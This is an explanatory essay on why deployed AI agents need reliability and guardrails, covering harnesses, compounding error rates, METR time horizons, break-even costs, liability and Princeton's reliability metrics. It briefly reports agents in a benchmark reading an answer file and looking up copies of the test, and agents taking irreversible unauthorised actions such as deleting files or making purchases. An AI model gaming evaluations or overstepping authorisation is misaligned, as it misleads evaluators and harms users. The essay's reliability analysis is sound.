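# Why economically useful AI agents need reliability and guardrails, and how that differs from a race toward general intelligence

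## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a computer system that uses a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out tasks as well as write text. Agents can sort files, send email, write software and place orders. As businesses began to give them paid work, several researchers, officials and companies began to argue that agents must above all be stable, controllable and limited in the harm they can do. They also argue that building such agents differs from the race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

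The difference between a chatbot and an agent is clearest when the model is wrong. If a chatbot helping someone clear out old documents mistakes a client report for a duplicate, the person may notice before deleting it, whereas an agent that makes the same mistake deletes the report. Tiezhen Wang, head of the Asia-Pacific ecosystem at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, made this point to The Wire China in March 2026 when discussing OpenClaw, an open-source agent then spreading fast in China. Language models work with probabilities, so there is always a small chance of a wrong answer, and an agent that runs while its owner sleeps "will turn these wrong words into action".

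*Raising lobsters* (Wain-Williams, 2026) quotes Rui Ma, founder of TechBuzz China, whose examples of such an action are emailing a client the wrong information, changing a database and making a purchase. The article also raises a different worry, that an agent might misread what its user wants and do something irreversible that nobody authorised. Checking the facts the model relied on would not prevent this, since they may all be correct.

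### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is often a piece of a word. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers train the model on an enormous quantity of writing to set these probabilities, then train it further so that its continuations read like helpful answers. Because picking each token usually involves some chance, the same request can produce different answers. On its own, the model can only produce text.

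To act, a model needs software around it, which engineers call the harness. The harness gives the model tools, such as a function that opens a file or searches the web, and runs a loop. It puts together a text containing the user's goal, the list of tools and the history so far, and passes this to the model. The model replies with either a finished answer or a request for a tool. For a request, the harness checks whether its rules permit the action. If they do, it carries out the action, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model gives its answer or the number of rounds reaches a limit. Because the model can only request a file's deletion and the harness executes it, the harness can block the request before the file is deleted.

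The programmer Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, says an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". However, Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition and compared the wording of two leading developers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, focuses on what the user gets, describing systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, focuses on who directs the work, describing models that direct their own processes and their own use of tools. Both descriptions fit a definition of an agent as a language model that has access to tools and takes a series of actions toward a goal.

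Willison objects to a looser usage, common in business, in which "agent" means a replacement for a member of staff. He argues that software cannot be accountable for anything, whereas a person can take responsibility for an action and learn from a mistake. If that is right, the people who deploy an agent are responsible for what it does, so they have a reason to care about its limits regardless of how clever it is.

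The harness, named after the gear that channels an animal's strength, stands between the model and its environment. It turns the model's text into actions, tracks the work from one call to the next, restricts which actions can go ahead, and stores what the agent needs to recover after an interruption. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University, Liu (2026) distinguishes the harness from two things people confuse with it. These are the environment, which consists of the files, browsers and databases in which the agent acts, and the platform, which is the commercial channel that delivers the agent to its users.

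A guardrail is any measure, inside or outside the model, that limits what an agent may do or catches a bad action before it takes effect. Training a model to refuse certain requests puts a guardrail inside it. A harness can add guardrails outside the model by asking for the user's approval before each payment, or by confining the agent to a sandbox, an isolated workspace from which damage cannot easily spread. Liu holds that agents need both kinds. Even a carefully trained model can still carry out a harmful action if its harness is permissive. A strict harness can keep a poor model from doing damage, but the model's work will still be poor. Outer guardrails also contribute to controllability, the ability of the user or operator to direct, stop and undo what an agent does.

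### Capability, reliability and general intelligence

Capability is what a model can do at least some of the time, and developers usually report it as average success on a test. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent performs, and how little harm it does when it fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws these dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long considered average performance insufficient.

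Two agents that each succeed nine times in ten can need very different amounts of checking. If one fails only on a particular kind of task, such as invoices in a foreign currency, a company can send those invoices to a human clerk and leave the rest to the agent. If the other fails at random, the company has to check everything it does. The average success rate also doesn't measure how serious the failures are, since a badly formatted date and a deleted database each count as one failure.

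General intelligence is harder to define, and the disagreement matters to the argument. OpenAI's 2018 charter uses an economic test, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead requires an AI to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores it from 0% to 100% with the kinds of test psychologists use on people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, also starts from human cognitive abilities, on the ground that no clear framework for measuring progress exists yet.

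Part of the confusion comes from treating breadth and level of ability as one scale. Musser separates them in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, giving the examples of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. In September 2026, after the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both spoke of AGI as having arrived. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither statement came with a definition or a test, and no generally accepted empirical test exists. From here on, AGI has its cognitive sense, AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Where a developer means something else, the difference needs to be stated.

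### The argument in five premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Paid work consists largely of long tasks with real consequences.
2. The value of an agent at such work therefore depends on how often it fails, and how badly.
3. Reliability does not follow automatically from capability.
4. Limits outside the model are therefore part of the product.
5. A developer that aims at general intelligence earns its rewards for other things.

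The claim about paid work is empirical, and it is less precise than it sounds. For *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, Goldman (2026) interviewed people who build or sell agents, and several distinguished between kinds of work. Yoav Shoham, cofounder of AI21 Labs, contrasted jobs where mistakes matter little, such as reading 10,000 websites overnight for interesting titbits, with the processes a company depends on, which have to be verifiable and repeatable. Both kinds earn money. Counting working hours by task length and the seriousness of a mistake would show how much work is of each kind. If most paid work turned out to be short and easy to check, that would undermine the argument. Task length is also partly a matter of choice, since a manager can split a long job into short pieces and have a person check each one.

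If failure governs value, buyers should pay more for an agent that fails less and abandon one whose failures are expensive. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer whom Goldman interviewed in February 2026, said that a system with 95% accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. But Rui Ma told Wain-Williams that people in China quickly try to turn a tool that works even 60% of the time into a service, a course or a plugin, so there is a market for unreliable agents. That market may not last, since Ma also said that some users of OpenClaw later paid people to uninstall it. Sales in the first weeks of a craze are poor evidence either way, and renewals after a year would be much better.

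Most of the dispute is about whether reliability automatically improves with capability. Rabanser and colleagues maintain that the two are independent, so a highly capable system can be unreliable and a less capable one can be highly reliable within its limits. They tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. But the two can't be completely independent. An agent that succeeded at every task on every run would be perfectly consistent by definition, so near the top of the scale, greater capability must improve at least the consistency part of reliability. The premise is easiest to defend for models that succeed often but not always.

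The word "automatically" also matters to the premise. If each new generation of models failed less often and less badly, that would refute the premise only if the improvement came without separate effort, and outsiders can rarely tell how much of a developer's work went into reliability specifically. A cleaner test would run an old and a new model in the same harness, repeat the same tasks many times, and compare how much their results vary and how much damage their failures do. Uneven benchmark scores are weaker evidence than they look. The AGI Society lists GPT-6 Astra at 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and at 41.4% on AutomationBench. Both figures are averages, so they show that capability varies across kinds of task, but not how consistently the model performs on any one task.

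The argument that unreliable agents need limits outside the model as part of the product assumes that those limits catch failures that training misses, and that their benefits outweigh their drawbacks. Otherwise, a developer could train the model better and leave the harness alone. Liu reports results that bear on part of this assumption. In one benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 48.4% in one harness and 56.8% in another. Liu cautions that such comparisons are not clean causal estimates, and they measure tasks completed rather than harm avoided. Still, they make it hard to dismiss the harness as irrelevant to performance.

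The most relevant evidence on outer limits would come from running an agent with and without a given limit and recording both the harm and the cost. High costs could undermine the premise. In conversation with Goldman, Bret Greenstein of the consulting firm West Monroe compared an agent to a toddler because someone has to oversee it. That oversight takes paid hours, and if it takes as long as doing the job, the limits use up the value they were meant to protect. Future models might also take over the harness's functions and make it unnecessary. Liu treats this as an open question but suspects that people will give stronger models more ambitious work and so need more scaffolding around them.

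What a developer is rewarded for is the hardest of the five to test, because it concerns motives and incentives as well as machines. An essay by Skorburg (2026) in *Will AI Harm Us?* uses Waymo, the driverless taxi company, to illustrate another order of development. Waymo began inside fenced-off areas of suburban Phoenix with new roads and good weather, became reliable there, and then used what it learned on the road to extend what its cars could do. Skorburg argues that developers of today's agents did roughly the opposite, releasing broad capabilities while reliability lagged far behind.

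The comparison shows that both orders are possible, but it does not show that the pursuit of AGI caused the second. A firm with no interest in AGI might also ship early to beat a competitor. Better evidence would come from comparing what developers with different aims measure, what they spend money on, and what makes them delay a release. If laboratories racing toward AGI invested as much in reliability as firms that build for a specified job, this last premise would be false, even if the other four were true.

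### Two claims that often run together

The first four premises lead to the conclusion that useful agents need guardrails (the guardrail claim). The fifth is meant to support a second conclusion, that pursuing usefulness is a different path from pursuing general intelligence (the separate-paths claim). The guardrail claim can be true while the separate-paths claim is false, though people tend to assert them together. For example, a laboratory that wants only AGI might sell agents to pay for its computers, find that customers won't buy them without permission checks and a way to undo mistakes, and discover that its own long research runs need the same things. It would then need guardrails both to sell useful agents and to reach AGI.

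Conversely, training alone might one day make models so dependable that external limits added nothing. Even then, some firms could practise deployment-focused development, building AI mainly to do specified work in existing organisations and products, while others pursued broad capability for its own sake.

How much building economically useful agents differs from pursuing AGI depends largely on the definition of AGI. Under OpenAI's economic definition, the two goals are nearly the same, since a system that loses clients' files does not outperform a careful clerk. They still differ because that definition requires AGI to be "highly autonomous". An agent that stops for approval before every payment may be very useful to an accounts department, but it falls short on autonomy because someone decided the approval was worthwhile. The gap can be wider under the cognitive definition. Controllability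 is not a mental ability, so an AI could in principle get full marks on *A Definition of AGI*'s tests even if its users had no dependable way to stop it.

The two claims also call for different remedies. If only the guardrail claim holds, the remedies are engineering and rules for deployment, and it hardly matters who built the model or why. If the separate-paths claim also holds, a government or investor who wants useful AI has reason to ask what a developer is aiming at before funding it. Evidence for one claim does not carry over to the other. For example, OpenClaw's failures are good evidence for the guardrail claim. But Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, created it as open-source software that anyone can adapt, and its users made many of the decisions about what it could reach on a computer. Its failures are therefore much weaker evidence about laboratories racing toward AGI,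 even where those laboratories built the models it used.

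## How error rates decide whether an agent is worth using

An agent usually takes many actions to finish one job, and a single bad one can spoil the result. A refund agent in an online shop might read the customer's message, find the order, compare its date with the returns policy, work out the amount and send the money. If it finds the wrong order, the refund will be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct. So even a small error rate at each step can make the whole job unreliable. This matters more when a failure does more damage and when nobody is likely to catch it first.

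### How errors compound

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, and every step has to succeed, the agent completes a job of n steps with probability p^n. At 99% per step, it would finish about 37% of its 100-step jobs (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). The 95% system that Anadkat called chaotic over 20 steps would finish about 36% of its 20-step jobs. To finish 90% of its 100-step jobs, an agent needs a per-step success rate of about 99.9% (the hundredth root of 0.9), or about one mistake per 1,000 steps, compared with ten for the 99% agent.

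| Success per step | Job of 10 steps | Job of 100 steps | Job of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

This arithmetic is too pessimistic for many real agents because it assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, when in practice they often cluster. Suppose an agent does every step correctly in 99 jobs and every step wrongly in the hundredth, because that customer wrote in a language it handles badly. Its per-step success rate is 99%, and it also finishes 99% of its jobs. A buyer who knows only the per-step rate can't distinguish this agent from one with independent errors that finishes 37%.

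Recovering from errors can matter just as much. Suppose software checks each step, catches 90% of the errors and lets the agent try once more. A 99% step then succeeds with probability 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99, about 0.9989, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. This assumes the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, even after a failure. If half of the errors come from a misunderstanding that the agent repeats every time, the chance is only about 57%. A retry also can't undo a sent email or a payment, so the software has to check those steps before the agent acts.

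A developer can also retry the whole job. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts. This helps a programmer with good automatic tests, who can use them to find an attempt that worked and discard the rest. It doesn't help someone booking a flight, because each failed attempt may have bought a ticket.

### The half-life of an agent

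Steps are hard to count because one agent may do in one command what another does in five. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, instead measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. It times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the agents' success rates. The curve gives each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task at which it is expected to succeed at a given rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* charts the horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%. These horizons measure human working time, and the agent may take much more or much less time.

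Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, proposed a very simple model of the early results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of human working time, however far into the task it has got. Success then decays with task length in the way a radioactive substance decays with time, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. If T is that half-life, the chance of success at a task of length t is

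2^(−t/T).

This is the same p^n formula with minutes in place of steps, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord took the model's good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, where failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The data covered 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning, and Ord left open whether other kinds of work would show the same pattern.

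In March 2025, the longest 50% horizon was about an hour. In METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

With T at 27 hours, an agent has an even chance of completing more than three days' work. The half-life model gives it an 80% horizon of 27 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 hours, which is about 8.7 hours. It would be 99% reliable only on jobs of up to about 23 minutes, and each further nine of reliability divides that limit by about ten.

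Even that is probably too generous, judging by METR's own 80% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model and the best in Ord's data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, a reasonable match for noisy data. The match was poor a year later, in February 2026, when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons at 14 and a half hours for 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%. The half-life model predicts 4 hours 40 minutes for 80%.

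In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published that same month, Ord dropped the assumption of constant risk. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had convinced Ord that an agent's risk of failure per minute is highest early in a task and then falls. The revised formula adds a second number, k, so the chance of success becomes 2^(−(t/T)^k). The half-life model is the case where k is 1, and a k below 1 means the risk falls over time. Hamilton's estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and newer models had much the same k as older ones, so progress had come from lowering the risk at every point in the task. With a 27-hour horizon, using a k of 0.6 instead of 1 greatly changes the predicted success rate on short tasks.

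| Success rate required | Longest task, constant risk (k = 1) | Longest task, falling risk (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

For tasks longer than 27 hours, agents instead do better than the half-life model predicts. Humans show the same pattern more strongly, with a k of about 0.37. In METR's early data, people succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant risk of failure, they would have succeeded at only 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. Perhaps people are better at noticing and repairing their own mistakes.

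Ord raised a more ordinary explanation in the original paper, which is that some tasks are harder per minute than others. If a test mixes easy and hard tasks, the average risk will fall with length even when the risk within each task is constant. The difference matters to a buyer because failures confined to a recognisable class of jobs, like the foreign-currency invoices, need far less checking than random ones.

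Nobody knows which curve is right at high success rates. METR fits a log-logistic curve, which matches the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord leans toward the shorter figure but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". One reason is that an agent that is right 99% of the time fails about once in a hundred tasks, so a test with a couple of hundred tasks records too few failures to determine the curve's shape.

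Human time is also a poor guide to difficulty for tasks that take a person about 2 to 30 minutes, a range that includes the half-life model's 23 minutes. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rose across this range. A 25-minute task may therefore be scarcely harder for an agent than a 3-minute one, and a small change in the agent's ability could move its horizon across most of the range.

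The 50% horizons are uncertain too, though less so. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, by then about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly all the tasks in the old test, which had few very long ones, and METR had often guessed how long those took humans. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the rate of improvement is more certain than the horizons themselves.

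### Benchmark tasks and delegated work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an answer that a computer or an expert can check. Work inside a company often has neither. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) presented data on how coding agents perform at the company's own research, and the results varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that agents handled 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

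Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do at real work. At 80% success, Naam's estimates of METR-style horizons for the companies' models were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A comparison with the best models of September gave ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, which imply internal 80% horizons of only about 12 and 9 minutes.

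The larger ratios are partly due to extrapolation. Naam's benchmark figure for September, 26.7 hours at 80% success, is extrapolated from models' scores on a different index. It is about as long as the horizon METR measured in November at 50% success. Replacing it with the 4.1 hours in the table above would cut the ratio for OpenAI from 133 to about 20, which is still very large.

Some delegated tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If one task in ten has no solution, an agent must succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On the half-life model, this alone nearly halves its 80% horizon. If one in five has no solution, no agent can have an 80% horizon.

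OpenAI's figures also fit poorly with a constant risk of failure. If agents succeed at 80% of 12-minute tasks, the half-life model predicts that they will succeed at only about 3% of three-hour tasks. Setting k to 0.6 raises the prediction to 32%, much closer to the reported 46%. The comparison is rough because the two figures may describe different models or different mixes of work, but it suggests that an agent can be useful for long jobs and still fail irritatingly often at short ones.

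An employer's standard may also be higher than a test's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from daily work at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None met the institute's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general capability.

### When an agent pays for itself

A 90% success rate may be excellent or disastrous depending on the job. Let V be the value of a success, L the loss from a failure and C the cost of running the agent once. On average a job brings in

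pV − (1 − p)L − C,

where p is now the chance of finishing the whole job correctly. This is positive when p exceeds (L + C)/(V + L).

Suppose a job is worth $50 and costs $2 to run. If a failure costs $10, perhaps for the few minutes someone spends discarding the result, the threshold is 12/60, or 20%, so an agent that fails at three jobs in four is still worth using. If a failure costs $1,000, perhaps because a client receives the wrong contract, the threshold is about 95%. At $10,000 it is about 99.5%.

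Each of these thresholds implies a maximum task length. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, the half-life model predicts a success rate of at least about 95% on tasks up to about 1 hour 50 minutes long, while the falling-risk version predicts it only up to about 18 minutes. When a failure costs $10,000, the limit is about 11 minutes under the half-life model and about 24 seconds under the falling-risk version. Two curves that fit METR's data about equally well can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether an agent is profitable, so a company would do better to test the agent on its own jobs than to rely on a chart.

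The formula compares using the agent with leaving the job undone, but often the alternative is a person who already does the job well. If that person costs $30 and almost never fails, the company makes $20 on each job without an agent. To make more than that, an agent has to succeed at more than 53% of jobs if a failure costs $10, and more than 97% if a failure costs $1,000. Chan (2025) makes the same point in *AI agents and the 90% problem* about an agent that gets hotel bookings right nine times in ten. The user has to check every booking and redo some of them, and may find it easier to make all the bookings without the agent.

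Estimating L is the difficult part because it is an average of losses that vary enormously. Suppose that out of 1,000 failures, 999 cost $10 each and one destroys a database worth $1 million. The average loss is then about $1,010. A company that tried the agent for a month might see only the $10 failures and conclude that it needed 20% reliability when it needed 95%. A guardrail that prevents the agent from deleting the database would bring L down to $10 without improving the model. Guardrails can therefore make a mediocre agent worth using by reducing the worst damage it can do.

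C can also be much higher than $2. Udinmwen reported that some AI researchers were running up costs of as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. At that level, even harmless failures are expensive, because the company pays for the computing whether or not the job succeeds.

### What review is worth

A person who checks the agent's work adds a cost to every job and prevents some of the losses. If a review costs k dollars (no relation to the k in Ord's formula) and catches a share d of the failures, it is worth having when

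k < (1 − p) × d × L.

Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time, a failure costs $1,000 and a reviewer catches 80% of failures. Review is then worth up to $80 per job. Using the earlier values for V and C, the company loses an average of $57 per job without review and makes an average of $8 with a review that costs $15. Review lowers the break-even success rate from about 95% to about 87%.

If the agent improves to 99%, the same review is worth only $8, and a company paying $15 for it would do better to stop. But if a failure costs $10,000, review is again worth up to $80, even for the better agent. So a more reliable model doesn't by itself make oversight pointless. If people give better models more dangerous work, L can rise as fast as the failure rate falls.

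The calculation leaves out the cost of failures caught in time, when somebody has to redo the rejected job or abandon it. It also holds d constant, but a reviewer who has approved 300 correct invoices in a row may no longer be reading the next one closely. The same review budget can be better spent on only the jobs where a mistake would be expensive, provided someone can identify them in advance.

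### Why drafting tools came first

Tools that draft text or code became widely used well before agents that finish jobs unattended. Chan explains this by distinguishing binary tasks, which an agent either completes or doesn't, from nonbinary ones, where each bit of progress is useful. A flight booking for the wrong day is useless or worse, but a draft contract that is 90% right saves time for a lawyer who would have reviewed it anyway.

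In the formula, a draft has a low L because nothing happens until a person acts on it, and reviewing it costs little because review is already part of the job. Code is especially favourable because automatic tests catch many errors and programmers keep earlier versions they can restore. An agent working overnight in a company's payment system has none of these advantages unless somebody builds them.

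AI use in 2025 fits this account reasonably well. Chan cites a study in which people used ChatGPT mostly for practical guidance and writing, and notes that Apple held back agent features for its phones because their error rate was unacceptable. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that AI was doing the work of 700 customer service staff, then returned to human agents in May 2025, citing lower quality. Agents also faced obstacles that better reliability would not have removed. When ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released a phone with a built-in agent in China, popular apps such as WeChat and Alipay blocked it, perhaps because their owners did not want a competitor's software operating them.

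Forecasts that companies will abandon their agents are weaker evidence. The research firm Gartner predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Gartner sells advice on buying and managing technology, so it has an interest in clients believing that projects go wrong without guidance. The deadline is still a year away. Even if the forecast proves right, it wouldn't show that errors caused the cancellations, because companies drop plenty of software projects for reasons unrelated to error rates.

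### Who pays for a failure

The calculation so far assumes that the company that gains V also pays L. If the company can leave that loss with its customers, L drops out and the threshold falls to C/V, which is 4% for the $50 job. The company could then profit from an agent that failed at 19 jobs in 20. Whether companies have a reason to pay for reliability therefore depends partly on whether the law makes them cover their customers' losses.

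The best-known case is Moffatt v. Air Canada, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Another page on the site said the opposite, and the airline refused his claim. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

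The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that gave wrong information, a simpler case than an agent that takes a wrong action with its user's permission. But the reasoning is hard to limit to chatbots, because it would be odd to hold a company responsible for what its software tells a customer but not for what it does to the customer's booking. The sum was trivial, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to thousands of people before anyone complains.

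Insurers worry about that kind of repetition. Ordinary insurance works because one client's fire is mostly independent of another's, but thousands of companies may run agents on the same model and suffer the same fault in the same week. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from their policies. One exclusion WR Berkley proposed would apply to claims arising from "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions for now. Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers adopt, made optional generative AI exclusions available for general liability policies in January 2026.

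In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses that AI tools cause. Such cover protects a company that could not survive a single very large loss, but it can't turn a bad agent into a good investment, because a premium that reflects the true risk costs at least as much as the average loss. Armilla assesses a model before insuring it and pays when the model performs worse than expected from that assessment. A company whose chatbot had always been wrong one time in ten would presumably have to bear the losses from those usual errors itself.

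## How reliability is measured and how far it has improved

Anyone who insures or uses an agent needs to know more than its average success rate. The agent may do a job well one day and badly the next, encounter a website that is down, or report complete confidence in a wrong answer. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University adapted ways of measuring such problems from aviation, nuclear power and the car industry. They presented the results in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

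### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

The group found four ideas that recur in the safety standards of different industries. Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, requires flight-critical software to be deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output. Robustness means coping when conditions get worse, which is why the FAA requires tests of sensors in turbulence and at extreme temperatures. Predictability means failing in ways that people can foresee, so American nuclear regulators model thousands of possible reactor failures. Safety means limiting the harm when something fails. The FAA's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

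Safety here covers only the damage an agent does when it gets a legitimate job wrong, for example by refunding too much money. It does not cover deliberate attacks or whether an AI's goals match those of its users.

Rabanser and colleagues divide the four dimensions into twelve metrics, each with a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
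| Consistency | Choice of actions | Whether successful runs use the same kinds of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether successful runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How little the cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and field names change, divided by normal accuracy |
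| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether 80% confidence means success 80% of the time |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
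| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity on tasks where it does break one |

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. If an agent reports 70% confidence after every task and is right 70% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its confidence to decide which jobs to check. That requires discrimination, which means reporting higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. Princeton's *Methodology* explains that a discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

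### Scoring consistency

To measure outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times, let p be the share of runs that succeed, and average

(2p − 1)²

over all the tasks. Three successes in five runs give a p of 0.6 and a score of 0.04. Four in five give 0.36 and five in five give 1. No successes at all also give 1, because an agent that always fails a task is perfectly consistent on it.

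Two agents that each succeed 60% of the time can therefore get very different scores, depending on whether they fail at particular tasks or at random. An agent that always completes the same 60 out of 100 tasks and always fails the other 40 scores 1, while an agent that completes each task in three out of five runs scores 0.04.

Running each task only five times inflates the scores of erratic agents. An agent with a 50% chance of succeeding at every task should score 0, but its expected score is 0.2 because it will succeed at some tasks four or five times out of five by luck.

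The preprint's formula for outcome consistency also had a mistake, which four readers noticed. It scored a task 0 unless all its runs had the same result, so four successes in five runs counted the same as three. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a web page where the group publishes its scores, describes the correction. *New Paper*, an article about the preprint by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency, which under the old formula was in effect the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed. The tracker's scores now run from 0.55 to 0.87, but most of that rise may come from the corrected formula rather than from better agents.

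### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because the worst harm is rare and an average would hide it. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. An agent that behaves perfectly on 99 tasks and causes the most serious kind of harm on the hundredth therefore scores 0.99. Including a safety score of 0.99 in the average would raise the overall score of any agent they tested.

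They propose treating safety as a hard constraint instead, so that good scores elsewhere can't make up for a decline. But the 0.99 is itself an average, which can hide a severe violation, so a buyer would have to read the record of individual violations to find out whether one of them was a deleted database.

The other three dimensions raise a milder version of the same problem. A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site for public reviews of research, objected that equal weights don't suit every use, since a bank cares far more about broken rules than about varying costs. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a 2026 proposal for testing agents in that industry, adopts the metrics but, instead of combining them, calls for a minimum result on each one, set in advance.

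### How the Princeton group tested agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two existing benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions that a person can usually answer with some patience but that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. The group used 165 of these questions. Tau-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent talks to a simulated customer, changes bookings and issues refunds under the airline's rules. The group used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

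Each agent did every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in how it picks tokens, though small differences in how servers carry out the computation can still change a result. To test robustness, they had another model reword the instructions in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. They also changed date formats and field names, and injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into one in five of the agent's tool calls. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, a language model, then checked the records for broken rules and rated how serious each violation was.

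Flaws in the GAIA setup show how fragile reliability measurements are. The agents could access a file containing the correct answers, and they often went straight to websites hosting copies of the test. The group closed these loopholes before producing the final results.

### What improved and what didn't

Over two years, accuracy rose steeply, but overall reliability improved only slightly and unevenly. The gain was moderate on tau-bench and almost absent on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. This may be because tau-bench's airline tasks are more structured, so an agent has fewer ways to go wrong.

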